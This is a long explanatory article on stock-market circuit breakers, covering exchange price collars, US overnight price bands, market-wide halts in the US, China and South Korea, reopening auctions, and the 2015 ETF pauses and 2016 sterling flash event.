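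Suppose a €25 share has a dynamic collar of 3% and a static collar of 8%. If the next trade would be at €24, a drop of 4%, the dynamic collar triggers an auction immediately. A 5% LULD band would have allowed that trade. If the price slips by 1% a minute in small steps, it never breaches the dynamic collar, but it reaches the static collar at €23 after a little over eight minutes. LULD would not stop that fall either, because its reference price would keep moving down.

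The static collar also interrupts a steady fall caused by real news. The exchange can limit this disruption by keeping the auction short and using its result as the new static reference price. The share can then fall further, but only after buyers have had a chance to respond.

The size of the collars matters as much as their design. None of the sharp falls in French shares that Bellia and colleagues studied triggered the exchange's price limits. EU law requires exchanges to be able to halt or restrict trading after a large, rapid price move, but exchanges choose their own thresholds, so an auction on one exchange doesn't necessarily stop trading in the same share elsewhere. LULD avoids this problem by using the same bands and pauses on every US venue, an approach adopted in response to the crash of 2010.

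### Overnight bands without automatic pauses

LULD's normal rules depend on a steady supply of trades and buyers, and both are scarce at night. Several US exchanges therefore introduced simpler price bands when they extended trading to 23 hours a day on 6 December 2026. These bands apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Eastern time on nights beginning Sunday through Thursday.

The overnight bands stay fixed as the price moves. Each listing exchange sets them before 9 p.m., using the day's official closing price and the last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of these two prices, and the upper band is 20% above the higher one. If the $25 stock closes at $25 and its last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. is at $24, the bands are $19.20 and $30.00.

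There is also a minimum width. For a stock that closed at $1 or more, each band must be at least $3 from its reference price. For a cheaper stock, the minimum is $1. This rule overrides the 20% limit for most stocks priced under $15, with some striking results:

| Closing price and last evening trade | Lower band | Upper band |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | $20 | $30 |
| $10 | $7 | $13 |
| $4 | $1 | $7 |
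| $2 | None in practice (below zero) | $5 |

The minimum prevents the bands on low-priced stocks from being only a few cents wide. But it also leaves stocks priced at $3 or less with no effective lower limit, although they can be among the hardest to sell. For leveraged funds, the exchanges multiply both the 20% and the minimum width by the fund's leverage.

Fixed bands eventually limit a slow fall. A $25 stock that falls by 1% a minute from 9 p.m. would reach $20 after about 22 minutes, whereas the daytime bands would keep moving down with it. However, fixed bands allow a much larger loss before they take effect.

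Overnight, venues reject orders that would trade outside the bands, and trading can continue inside them. Reaching a band doesn't trigger an automatic pause, but the listing exchange can halt the stock if staff decide this is necessary, for example because the bands are preventing the price from adjusting to news. Once halted, the stock cannot reopen until the overnight session ends, so a halt at 9:30 p.m. lasts at least six and a half hours.

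The price band takes effect instantly, but human judgment again delays intervention because someone has to decide whether to halt a stock at its limit, possibly at two in the morning. That person has to weigh the risk of bad trades against the certainty that a halt will lock everyone out for the rest of the night.

According to the SEC notice, the exchanges saw little point in a five-minute pause because they doubted that enough traders would be present at night for a reopening auction to produce a reliable price. They chose 20% because existing private overnight trading venues used the same figure. They ended the bands at 4 a.m. because companies often publish results early in the morning, and investors need to trade on them freely. No LULD bands therefore apply between 4 a.m. and 9:30 a.m., so a stock held at its lower band at 3:59 a.m. could fall below it a minute later.

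The SEC approved this approach in August 2026 in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), after receiving no public comments. It reasoned that the bands would protect investors from extreme prices when there were few buyers and sellers, while still letting prices respond to news. Using an evening price as well as the closing price would account for news released after the market closed. Keeping a halted stock closed until morning would let trading resume when more buyers and sellers were likely to be available. The SEC also valued having the same limits on every venue, and it described the rules as a first step.

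The exchanges expected the bands to affect trading very rarely. They counted the securities that came close to a 20% limit in trading on Blue Ocean, one of the private overnight venues. On an average day, these included no S&P 500 stocks, 0.6 exchange-traded products and 0.4 other stocks, accounting for less than 0.1% of volume.

The exchanges acknowledged a weakness in that estimate. Blue Ocean already rejected orders more than 20% from an earlier price, so its trading records couldn't show how far prices might have moved without a limit. The exchanges instead counted moves of 18% or more, assuming that a stock about to breach the limit would usually approach it first. That assumption fits a gradual fall but might not fit a mistyped order. The records also came from a small market. Overnight trading made up 0.8% of US volume in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.1% in 2021, according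 to the Associated Press's *Wall Street was up all night* (2026).

The first night on the exchanges was quiet. MarketWatch's *How 23/5 stock trading is going* (2026) reported that investors traded about 51% more S&P 500 shares between 9 p.m. on Sunday and the market's opening on Monday morning than in the previous Monday's early-morning session alone. But the total was lower than in the early-morning sessions of the preceding Thursday and Friday, which suggests that the extra hours added little. Bruce Markets, another private overnight venue, handled 174 million shares that night, in line with the previous month, so the exchanges did not appear to have taken much of its business.

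Neither news report mentioned a stock reaching an overnight band or an exchange declaring a halt. A single calm night would be a poor test, because the exchanges expected only about one security a day to be affected. The difficult case is a sudden shock when few market makers are active, which may not happen for months.

The exchanges plan to publish results in their quarterly reports, beginning with the first full quarter of overnight trading. They also expect to propose permanent rules in time to introduce them by the fourth quarter of 2027. These may include narrower bands, different percentages for the two tiers, and bands that move if a stock stays at its limit. Moving bands would let prices adjust to overnight news without a halt, but they would also let a persistent seller push the price well beyond the original limit. The exchanges will therefore have to decide how long a stock must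 stay at its limit before the band moves.

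## Setting a halt for the whole market

LULD pauses one stock at a time. In a crash that hits every stock, exchanges would have to pause thousands separately, and some would reopen while others were still falling. A market-wide halt stops trading in all stocks at once after an index falls by a set percentage. Traders know that percentage in advance, and economists disagree about whether the prospect of a halt steadies a falling market or speeds up the fall.

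### The US triggers

Under the US rule, only a fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close can halt the whole market. According to IFLR's *PRIMER*, a guide from the early weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, falls of 7% and 13% each stop trading in stocks and options for 15 minutes, but only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

If the S&P 500 closed at 7,000 points yesterday, today's triggers are:

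| Fall | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6,510 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 6,090 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | 5,600 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

If the index drops to 6,510 at 10 a.m., trading stops until 10:15. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, so the index could recover, fall through 6,510 again at noon and continue down to 6,090 before trading stopped again. If it first reached 6,090 at 3:30 p.m., trading would continue. The market closes at 4 p.m., so a halt would use up half the time left.

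These thresholds took effect in April 2013, replacing the ones that did not halt trading on 6 May 2010. A fall in the S&P 500 as large as the Dow's that afternoon would now trigger a halt.

The reference price stays fixed all day, so a slow fall can trigger a halt as well as a fast one. But the index averages hundreds of companies, so sharp falls in a few of them may barely move it. A company making up 5% of the index could lose all its value and lower the index by only 5%. In 2012, Knight Capital's faulty router disrupted dozens of stocks without triggering a market-wide halt. The rule is meant for selling that spreads across the whole market, as it did from futures to shares in 2010.

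### Four halts in ten days

From 1988 to the start of 2020, the US rule halted trading on only one day, 27 October 1997. The pandemic then triggered four halts in ten days, as Vereckey notes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from MIT's business school. Each halt followed a 7% fall in the market.

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the previous day |
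|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped, although it never reached the 13% trigger.

Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the 9:30 opening, and the one on 16 March came about a second after it. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, told IFLR that most of the halts were "totally unnecessary". Regular trading had been closed all night, but futures had traded and some exchanges had been open since 4 a.m. An opening auction had just gathered the waiting orders and set a price. Each halt stopped trading for 15 minutes so that exchanges could hold another auction.

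Exchanges could avoid a halt just after the opening by measuring the fall from the opening auction instead of the previous close. But if the index closed at 7,000 and opened at 6,600, the 7% trigger would then be at 6,138, so the index would have to fall 12.3% from the previous close before trading stopped.

A working group of exchanges and other market participants reviewed the four halts and reported in March 2021. It concluded that the rule had worked as intended and that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. It recommended keeping the three thresholds, the 15-minute halts and the S&P 500 as the index. It opposed changing the rule to prevent halts soon after the market opens.

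Chen, an MIT finance professor whose research Vereckey describes, reached a less favourable conclusion. He saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the trigger in March 2020, and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts. The two conclusions are compatible, since a halt can be both orderly and unnecessary. Nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without the rule, and prices that calm down after a 15-minute halt might have done so anyway.

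### How a pause could bring buyers back

Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein made an influential theoretical case for halts in 1991. They started with a buyer's uncertainty about the price at which an order will trade, which they called transactional risk. A crash can then develop in steps:

1. A wave of selling uses up the money that market makers are willing to risk.
2. Prices start to move so fast that buyers can't tell what price their orders will get.
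3. Investors who think shares are cheap hold back, or buy less than they would at a known price.
4. Without those buyers, the next sales push prices down further.
5. A halt gives buyers time to learn how many shares are for sale and to send orders to an auction, where everyone trades at one price.

Suppose a fund thinks a share is worth $50, and the last trade was at $46. If the fund could be sure of paying $46, it would expect to gain $4. In a fast market, its order might be equally likely to trade at $42 or $54. The fund would still gain $2 on average, but half the time it would lose $4, so a cautious manager might wait.

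The fund could use a limit order to avoid paying more than $46. This weakens the argument, particularly now that programs can send and cancel limit orders in microseconds. But if bad news arrives before the fund can cancel its order, sellers will trade against it at a price that is now too high. Late data, like the delayed quotes of 6 May 2010, increases this risk.

This case for halts depends on whether buyers learn anything during the pause. They may return with more confidence if they can see the imbalance of orders and check for news. A halt that only stops trades for 15 minutes leaves them no better informed, and more sellers may have joined the queue by the time it ends.

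### Racing to sell before the halt

The main argument against halts is the magnet effect, the tendency of prices to move faster towards a threshold because traders expect a halt there. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. A trader who needs to sell a lot of shares normally spreads the sales out to get a better price. If a halt seems likely, the trader sells sooner at a worse price rather than risk being unable to sell later, and the extra selling makes the halt more likely.

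For example, suppose the S&P 500 is down 6.5%, every $1 billion of rapid selling lowers it by another 0.1 percentage points, and funds have $5 billion of shares to sell. If they spread the sales over the afternoon, new buyers can arrive between sales and the index may never reach the 7% trigger. If they all sell within a minute, which is sensible for each fund that fears being locked in, the index falls by half a percentage point and their combined selling causes the halt.

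Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing found that a magnet effect can arise even without traders who have a fixed amount to sell by a deadline. They built a mathematical model of a stock market and compared its prices with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, a halt forces investors to keep their shares while news continues to arrive. This makes shares riskier to own just before a halt, so some investors want to hold fewer of them, and the price must fall until others are willing to buy. As the threshold gets closer, selling pressure increases and the price has to fall further.

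In this model, the rule generally lowers share prices because investors account for the chance of a future halt. It also makes prices more volatile near the threshold and makes large drops more likely than large rises.

A halt can also ease or worsen a market run, which resembles a bank run. Suppose ten funds each think they might need cash tomorrow. If the other nine sell first, market makers will already own a lot of shares and will pay much less for more. Each fund has a reason to sell today, even if none ends up needing the money. An unexpected halt could interrupt the run and give the funds time to find out that few of them need to sell. But if the funds expect a halt, each has another reason to sell early, before trading stops.

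The researchers tested their predictions with records of individual E-Mini trades from 2013 to 2020. For each moment, they measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger. As the market got closer, prices became more volatile, further drops became more likely and trading increased. Volatility also rose faster near the trigger, as the model predicted. This approach provides more observations than studying halts directly, because the market approaches a threshold much more often than it reaches one.

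The results are consistent with a magnet effect, but fear of a halt is only one possible explanation. A market close to a 7% trigger has usually just fallen a long way, and large falls tend to come with volatile prices and heavy trading even without a circuit breaker. The time of day could help separate the effect of fearing a halt from the effect of the fall itself. A 6.5% fall at 3:20 p.m. leaves the market close to a halt, but the same fall at 3:30 does not, because the 7% trigger stops applying at 3:25. If traders behaved differently at the two times, and the difference was larger than on ordinary afternoons, that would be stronger evidence that the rule affected the selling.

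### How far away to put the threshold

Both sides of the argument give regulators a reason to avoid a tight threshold. If a modest fall triggers a halt, the halt will often interrupt investors trading on real news, and the market will spend more time close enough to the trigger for a magnet effect to matter.

How tight a trigger is depends on how much the index normally moves. The table shows estimates of how often an index would reach each trigger at different levels of volatility, measured by the standard deviation of its daily changes. The estimates assume that daily changes follow a bell curve and that prices move smoothly all day, starting from the previous close.

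| Daily standard deviation | 5% trigger | 7% trigger | 8% trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |
| 2% | Every 4 months | Every 8 or 9 years | Every 63 years |
| 3% | Every 10 or 11 trading days | Every 10 weeks | Every 6 months |
| 4% | Every 5 trading days | Every 12 or 13 trading days | Every 22 trading days |

Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so the table's figures for calm markets are too low. The table still shows that halts become much more frequent as volatility rises. A 7% trigger is a rare emergency measure when the standard deviation is 2%, but it would stop the market about twice a month at 4%.

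Chen therefore recommends setting the threshold relative to volatility, with wider limits in markets such as China's, where prices normally move more than in the US. He warns that using a tight threshold to calm a volatile market "could backfire". He also recommends looking for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on the price alone. For example, an exchange might halt trading only after both a 7% fall and a collapse in the number of waiting buy orders. This would prevent some unnecessary halts, but the rule would be harder to design, and in a fast crash the extra check could delay the halt further.

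The gap between thresholds also matters. When trading resumes after a 7% halt in the US, the index must normally fall another six percentage points to trigger the next one. If the gap is much smaller, traders return to a market that may soon halt again.

### China's four trading days

China tested an unusually tight version of the rule in January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the previous year. The halts were based on the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5% move in the index in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

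The rule took effect on Monday 4 January. By Thursday, it had closed the market twice.

| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading stops | 1:13 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:28 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 1:34 p.m. | 9:59 a.m. |
| Trading time before the 5% halt | 133 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Trading time between halts | About 6 minutes | About 2 minutes |

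On Thursday, investors had only about 14 minutes to trade all day. The regulator, the China Securities Regulatory Commission, suspended the rule that evening.

After each pause, the index fell fast enough to suggest a magnet effect. On 4 January, it took more than two hours of trading to fall 5%, then lost another two percentage points in six minutes, nearly nine times its earlier average speed. Investors who returned from the pause had good reason to sell quickly, because the index was close to the next threshold, which would stop them from selling until the following day. The regulator also said that a magnet effect had added to the fall.

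However, the regulator also said that the circuit breaker was not the main cause. Investors had other reasons to sell. The Chinese currency was weakening, and a temporary ban on share sales by large shareholders was due to end on 8 January. Each 5% fall happened before that day's pause, although investors may have sold early because they expected one. Sell orders could also have built up during the 15-minute pause and made prices fall quickly when trading restarted, even if nobody feared another halt.

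Shares kept falling after China dropped the rule, which supports the view that bad news drove much of the selling. The Shanghai Composite, a broader index of shares listed in Shanghai, closed down 5.3% on 11 January and 6.4% on 26 January. When the rule was in force, both falls that reached 5% continued to 7% within minutes of trading resuming. Two days with the rule and two without are too few for a reliable comparison, and the indices differ, but the contrast fits a magnet effect between the two thresholds.

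Most plausibly, the news started the falls and the rule made them worse. The episode is strong evidence against setting the threshold for a full-day closure just beyond the one for a short pause. It is weaker evidence about a system like the American one, where the first threshold is higher and the gap to the next is three times as wide.

### South Korea's eleven halts

South Korea's thresholds for the KOSPI, its main share index, are wider than China's were, but volatile trading in 2026 made halts common there too. Under the rules in Korea Exchange's *Circuit Breakers in stock market*, trading stops for 20 minutes if the index stays more than 8% below the previous close for one minute. A fall of more than 15% can trigger another 20-minute halt, and a fall of more than 20% closes the market for the day. Both later steps also require the index to have fallen at least 1% further since the previous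 halt.

The one-minute condition prevents a momentary drop from stopping the whole market, but it also delays the halt by a minute. If the index is falling by 1% a minute when it crosses the 8% line, it will be down about 9% by the time trading stops. During the 20-minute halt, traders can cancel orders but can't enter new ones. When the halt ends, the exchange collects orders for another ten minutes and trades them at a single price, as 성 (2026) explains in *美 CPI 쇼크에 '휘청'⋯코스피·코스닥 나란히 '서킷 브레이커'*. Continuous trading stops for about half an hour in total.

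On 6 November 2026, KOSPI trading halted for the eleventh time that year, according to 김 (2026), in *코스피, 서킷브레이커 이어 매도 사이드카 발동*. Other reports, including The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), called it the tenth. The higher count is better supported, because 陈 and 孙 (2026), in *韩国股市暴跌 年内第十次触发熔断机制*, had already counted the 15 October halt as the tenth. 문 (2026), in *4% 떨어진 건 일도 아냐” 밥 먹듯 사이드카*, counted nine halts that year by 29 July, out of 15 in the market's history.

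Eleven halts by early November is roughly one every 19 trading days. By Chen's reasoning, an 8% threshold had become tight for Korea's market that year, even though it was wider than the US one. Raising Korea's threshold would mean fewer interruptions but larger losses before each halt.

The two days in late July show how little a halt can do when investors want to keep selling. The KOSPI fell 10.84% on 28 July despite a halt, as 뉴스토마토's *코스피·코스닥, 또 동반 서킷브레이커…이틀째 거래 중단* (2026) reported. The next day it fell another 8%, and when trading halted again at 12:32 p.m., it was about 18% below its close on 27 July. The exchange measures each day's fall from the previous close, so the two-day loss did not count as a 15% fall.

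South Korea also has a separate halt for the KOSDAQ, its market for smaller and technology companies. The KOSDAQ halted about 13 minutes before the KOSPI on 29 July, and about 15 minutes before it on 15 October. Both times, investors could still sell shares on the KOSPI while the KOSDAQ was halted. Some selling may have moved to the KOSPI as a result, much as orders may have moved between US exchanges in 2010. But the same bad news was pushing both markets down, and two cases are too few to show how much selling moved.

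### Stopping only the programs

South Korea has a milder control called a "sidecar", similar to the old American one. It suspends program trading for five minutes but lets other share trading continue. According to *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026), the exchange introduced it in 1996 to stop sharp moves in futures from spreading to shares. The US scrapped its sidecar in 1999.

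The KOSPI sidecar takes effect when futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of large companies, move at least 5% and stay there for one minute. It suspends program orders to sell if the futures have fallen, or program orders to buy if they have risen. Futures trading and individual investors' ordinary orders continue.

Suppose futures are down 5% and shares only 3%. For five minutes, the sidecar stops arbitrage programs from selling shares to close that gap. If the futures fell because of one large, badly handled order, they may recover before the programs can push share prices down further. If they fell because of real news, share prices will probably fall to match after the five minutes.

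Under the Korea Exchange rules for the KOSDAQ's own sidecar, program traders can't cancel or correct orders during the suspension, and the suspended orders rejoin the market in the sequence the exchange accepted them. Critics quoted by Lee argue that such a backlog can make prices volatile again when the five-minute suspension ends. They also expect a magnet effect, in which traders hurry to send program orders before the suspension starts.

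The sidecar is supposed to trigger at a smaller move than the market-wide halt, and it usually comes first. On 9 March 2026, it suspended program selling at about 9:06 a.m., and the market-wide halt followed at about 10:32, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Circuit Breaker Halts KOSPI Trading for 20 Minutes Amid Plunge*. On 29 July, the sidecar started at about 10:55 a.m., according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp decline* (2026). That was more than an hour and a half before that day's halt.

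On 6 November the order was reversed:

| Time (a.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Trading opens after a fall in US technology shares overnight |
| 9:03 | The KOSPI has been down more than 8% for a minute, and trading stops for 20 minutes |
| 9:23 | The exchange starts collecting orders to trade at a single price |
| About 9:33 | Continuous trading resumes |
| 9:34 | The sidecar suspends program selling |

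The times of the halt and the sidecar come from Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026), and the two steps between them follow from the exchange's rules. The rules also explain why the order was reversed. The sidecar can't take effect during the first five minutes of trading, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Followed by KOSDAQ... First Buy Sidecar of the Year*. With the one-minute condition, the earliest it can start is about 9:06. The market-wide halt had no such waiting period, so it stopped all trading before the milder control was available.

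By 9:34, the sidecar was almost certain to follow. The KOSPI had been down 8.55% during the halt, so futures would probably have needed to recover by more than three percentage points to avoid the 5% trigger. The overnight news had already given investors a reason to sell at the open, so the sidecar's activation doesn't show that programs had begun a new wave of selling. A control designed to block a fall that starts in futures could have done little about investors selling on the news.

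The case shows that two controls with different thresholds don't always act in order of severity. The exchange could let the sidecar start at the opening, but the sidecar would then often be triggered by overnight news before share prices had settled. It could instead delay the market-wide halt for the first few minutes, as Angel's criticism of the US halts suggests, but this would risk larger losses if the opening price was badly wrong.

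Lee reports that the sidecar had taken effect 43 times on the KOSPI by 30 July, compared with 26 during the 2008 financial crisis. Only nine market-wide halts had occurred by then, so most sidecars did not lead to one. This is weak evidence that they worked, because rising prices triggered some of them and many of the falls might have stopped at 6% or 7% anyway. The days when a halt did follow do not prove that the sidecar failed, because selling was heaviest on those days. Shin Se-don, an emeritus economics professor at Sookmyung Women's University, told Lee that some correction was inevitable because the market had risen so much.

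On 23 November the exchange suspended program selling for the second trading day in a row (The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026)). The next morning the KOSPI jumped more than 5%, and the exchange suspended program buying at 9:06, about the earliest time the rules allow (The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026)).

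## Reopening trading and cancelling bad trades

After a halt, an exchange has to find a price at which trading can restart. It may also have to decide what to do about trades made at bad prices before the halt. Both decisions affect whether buyers will step in the next time prices fall.

### How a reopening auction sets a price

In ordinary trading, an order trades as soon as a matching order arrives, so one seller may get $23.75 and the next only $23.00. A reopening auction collects orders first, then fills as many as it can at a single price.

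Take the $25 stock from the earlier example, which the listing exchange paused because sellers kept offering shares at the lower band of $23.75. The restart takes several steps:

1. During the five-minute pause, traders enter, change and cancel orders, but nothing trades.
2. The exchange publishes the price the auction would currently produce and the imbalance, which is the number of shares that buyers or sellers would be left wanting to trade at that price.
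3. When the pause ends, the exchange adds up how many shares traders would buy and sell at each price.
4. It chooses the price at which the most shares change hands, and every trade in the auction takes place at that price.
5. Ordinary trading restarts, with new price bands based on the auction price.

Suppose traders have sent market orders to buy 500 shares and sell 3,000, plus the limit orders in the second and third columns below. The next two columns show the total number of shares traders would buy and sell at each price, including the market orders.

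| Price | Buy orders with this limit | Sell orders with this limit | Total to buy | Total to sell | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24.20 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 11,000 | 1,500 |
| $24.00 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 8,500 | 3,000 |
| $23.80 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 6,500 | 5,000 |
| $23.50 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 8,000 | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| $23.00 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

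The auction price is $23.50 because 5,500 shares can trade at that price, more than at any other. Buyers who bid more get all the shares they ordered and pay $23.50. Those who bid exactly $23.50 split the remaining 500 shares.

Waiting could change the auction price. If an order to buy 2,000 shares at up to $24.00 arrived during another minute of waiting, the price would rise to $23.80. If market orders to sell 5,000 shares arrived instead, it would drop to $23.00. The exchange can't know which will arrive. A longer wait gives more traders time to respond, but it also keeps investors from exiting their positions and leaves other markets without a current price.

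Exchanges usually also set a collar on the auction price, so that a few mistaken orders can't restart a stock at an absurd price. A tight collar causes trouble when the imbalance is real. Suppose the extra 5,000 shares arrive and the collar doesn't allow an auction below $23.50. Sellers then have 10,500 shares to sell at that price, and buyers want only 8,000. The stock restarts with 2,500 shares still on offer, which may quickly trigger another pause.

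In an interview for the New York Stock Exchange report *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (2016), one trader suggested "not a time-based halt but a liquidity-based halt", meaning that a stock should stay closed until enough buyers have arrived. Wilson, Pearson and colleagues favoured extending halts until the imbalance between buy and sell orders cleared, but accepted that longer halts in shares could leave ETFs mispriced for longer. Both concerns arose from chaotic trading on one morning in summer 2015.

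### Overlapping pauses on 24 August 2015

US shares opened sharply lower on Monday 24 August 2015, after heavy falls abroad. SEC staff examined that morning's trading in a research note dated 29 December, according to National Law Review's *Research Note* (2016). Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the note's main findings.

SPY, the most heavily traded S&P 500 fund, opened 5.2% below Friday's close. It was down 7.8% by 9:35 a.m. and back above its opening price by 9:40. In the first 15 minutes, more than a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 traded at least 10% below their previous close.

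On August 24, LULD, then two years old, produced 1,278 trading pauses, compared with about 39 on a normal day. SEC staff counted 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, a category made up mostly of ETFs, as InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported. The affected products averaged more than three pauses each, but about 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

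An ETF normally trades close to the value of the shares it holds because of arbitrage. If the fund becomes too cheap, large trading firms buy it and sell the shares it holds. They can exchange fund shares for the underlying ones, so the gap is almost a guaranteed profit. But a firm needs to know what the holdings are worth and be able to sell them.

Suppose a fund holds ten stocks that were each worth $10 per fund share on Friday. Six are trading at $9.50, for a total of $57. The other four are paused and last traded at $9.00, which adds $36 and makes the fund look worth $93. A market maker thinks the paused stocks could restart anywhere between $7.00 and $9.50, so the fund might be worth from $85 to $95. The market maker also can't sell those four stocks to protect itself, so it might reasonably bid only $84 or not bid at all.

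If sellers accept that bid, the fund's price may fall far enough to trigger a pause in the fund's trading. Firms that were using the fund's price to estimate the value of the paused stocks then lose that information. According to the fund company Global X ETFs, some ETFs traded more than 40% away from the value of their holdings, many of which had fallen far less.

The NYSE's opening procedure also contributed to the missing prices. On volatile days, its market makers open some stocks by hand to find a better price. By 9:35, the exchange had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 stocks it listed, though they were already trading on other venues.

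Missing prices can't fully explain the discounts, however. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 holds no NYSE-listed stocks, and all its holdings opened on time at 9:30. Its discount was still as bad as that of a major S&P 500 fund, as Nadig (2015) notes in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*. Wilson and colleagues make the same point, which also defends their employer's slow opening.

In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) compared trading in 926 ETFs that day with trading in the same funds on four earlier Mondays, to find how funds that paused differed from those that didn't. The quarter of funds with the biggest jumps in volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The quarter with the biggest losses of waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest.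 Fund size and normal trading volume made no consistent difference.

How closely a fund moved with the broad market was the best predictor of a pause. Funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that moved with it least. This is consistent with a wave of selling, because investors rushing to get out of US shares would sell these funds. It is also consistent with a breakdown in arbitrage, because these funds held the US stocks that were hardest to price. The study used public data that didn't identify traders, and it couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

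### Pauses that led to more pauses

Trading in many funds resumed and then paused again. Wilson and colleagues found that 79 securities listed on NYSE Arca, NYSE's main market for ETFs, had five or more pauses each. Those 79 accounted for 552 of the exchange's 999 pauses.

Narrow auction collars were one reason. Another was that market makers often stayed out of the reopening auctions, which "perpetuated the cycle", according to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, a summary of remarks by the brokerage executive Eric Noll. Trading could also restart two or three milliseconds before the new price bands arrived. That day, 4,059 trades in 453 securities took place outside the bands in such gaps, and some of the resulting price drops immediately triggered another pause.

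The bands also hindered the recovery. In 2015 they were still twice as wide before 9:45, so a heavily traded fund could fall in steps of 10% before then but had to recover in steps of 5% afterwards. Three 10% falls take a $100 fund to about $73, and it then needs seven 5% rises to get back above $100. If every step ended in a five-minute pause, trading would be paused for 15 minutes during the fall and 35 minutes during the recovery. More than 60% of the day's pauses came as prices were rising, and 88% of those came after the bands narrowed.

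The market-wide halt might have replaced this patchwork with one coordinated stop, but it never triggered because the official S&P 500 index fell only 5.2%, short of the 7% threshold. The index generally used prices from each stock's listing exchange, so it used Friday's closing price for any stock the NYSE had not yet opened. SEC staff estimated from live trades on all venues that SPY's holdings had fallen 8%. An index based on up-to-date prices would probably have triggered the halt within minutes of the opening.

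A market-wide halt would also have had drawbacks. Some market makers said they had held back partly because they feared being stuck with their holdings during one. But it is not clear that 1,278 separate pauses were less disruptive.

### What changed after 2015

The exchanges first corrected the reference price for stocks that opened without a trade. LULD had used the midpoint between the best bid and offer, which can be meaningless when the only quotes are far apart. It now uses the previous close. Wilson and colleagues expected this change to remove 80% to 90% of spurious pauses, and the SEC later reported that the number of pauses had dropped significantly.

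Since the exchanges changed the restart rules in November 2017, no venue may resume trading in a paused stock until the listing exchange has held its auction, which gathers buyers in one place. If the auction can't produce a price inside its collar, the exchange extends the pause and widens the collar, repeating both steps if necessary. In the example above, trading would stay paused until more buyers arrived or the collar reached $23.00, instead of restarting with 2,500 shares unsold.

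This change slows reopening somewhat but makes the first restart more likely to last. The exchanges told the SEC in 2018 that prices had been stable after reopenings, including during a volatile spell that February. They also acknowledged that nothing like 24 August had happened since the change, so it had not been tested in conditions that severe.

### Sterling's fall on 7 October 2016

A halt can disturb a linked market even if it works as intended. Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell about 9% against the dollar in less than a minute and then recovered most of the loss. Traders can exchange pounds for dollars immediately in the spot market, or use futures at CME in Chicago to agree a price for a later exchange. CME had automatic pauses, but the main spot platforms did not.

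The fullest account is *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), by the BIS, the Bank for International Settlements. It gives this sequence, with spot prices from one of the main trading platforms:

| Time (a.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:07:03 | The pound starts to fall from $1.2600 |
| 12:07:15 | The spot price reaches $1.24, and CME pauses futures for ten seconds |
| 12:07:29 | Futures hit their daily limit and can't trade below $1.2217 |
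| 12:07:34 | The spot price reaches $1.20, and several platforms run out of buy orders |
| 12:07:41 | The pound trades at $1.1491 |
| 12:09:29 | CME halts futures for two minutes |
| 12:11:29 | Futures reopen with a lower limit |
| 12:11:57 | CME pauses futures for another ten seconds |

In the four minutes and 14 seconds after the first pause began, futures could trade freely for only about four seconds. Some banks and trading firms used futures prices to set their spot quotes and traded futures to hedge the pounds they bought. When the pound traded at $1.1491, the lowest price the futures market could show was 6% higher. For an automated market maker comparing the two prices, a gap that large was a plausible sign of a data error and a good reason to stop quoting.

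The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the pause made the pound's fall worse. The gap between spot bids and offers widened sharply just as the pause began, and the pound then lost another 7% in 26 seconds. In 2010, by contrast, CME's five-second pause in share-index futures came at the lowest point of the fall.

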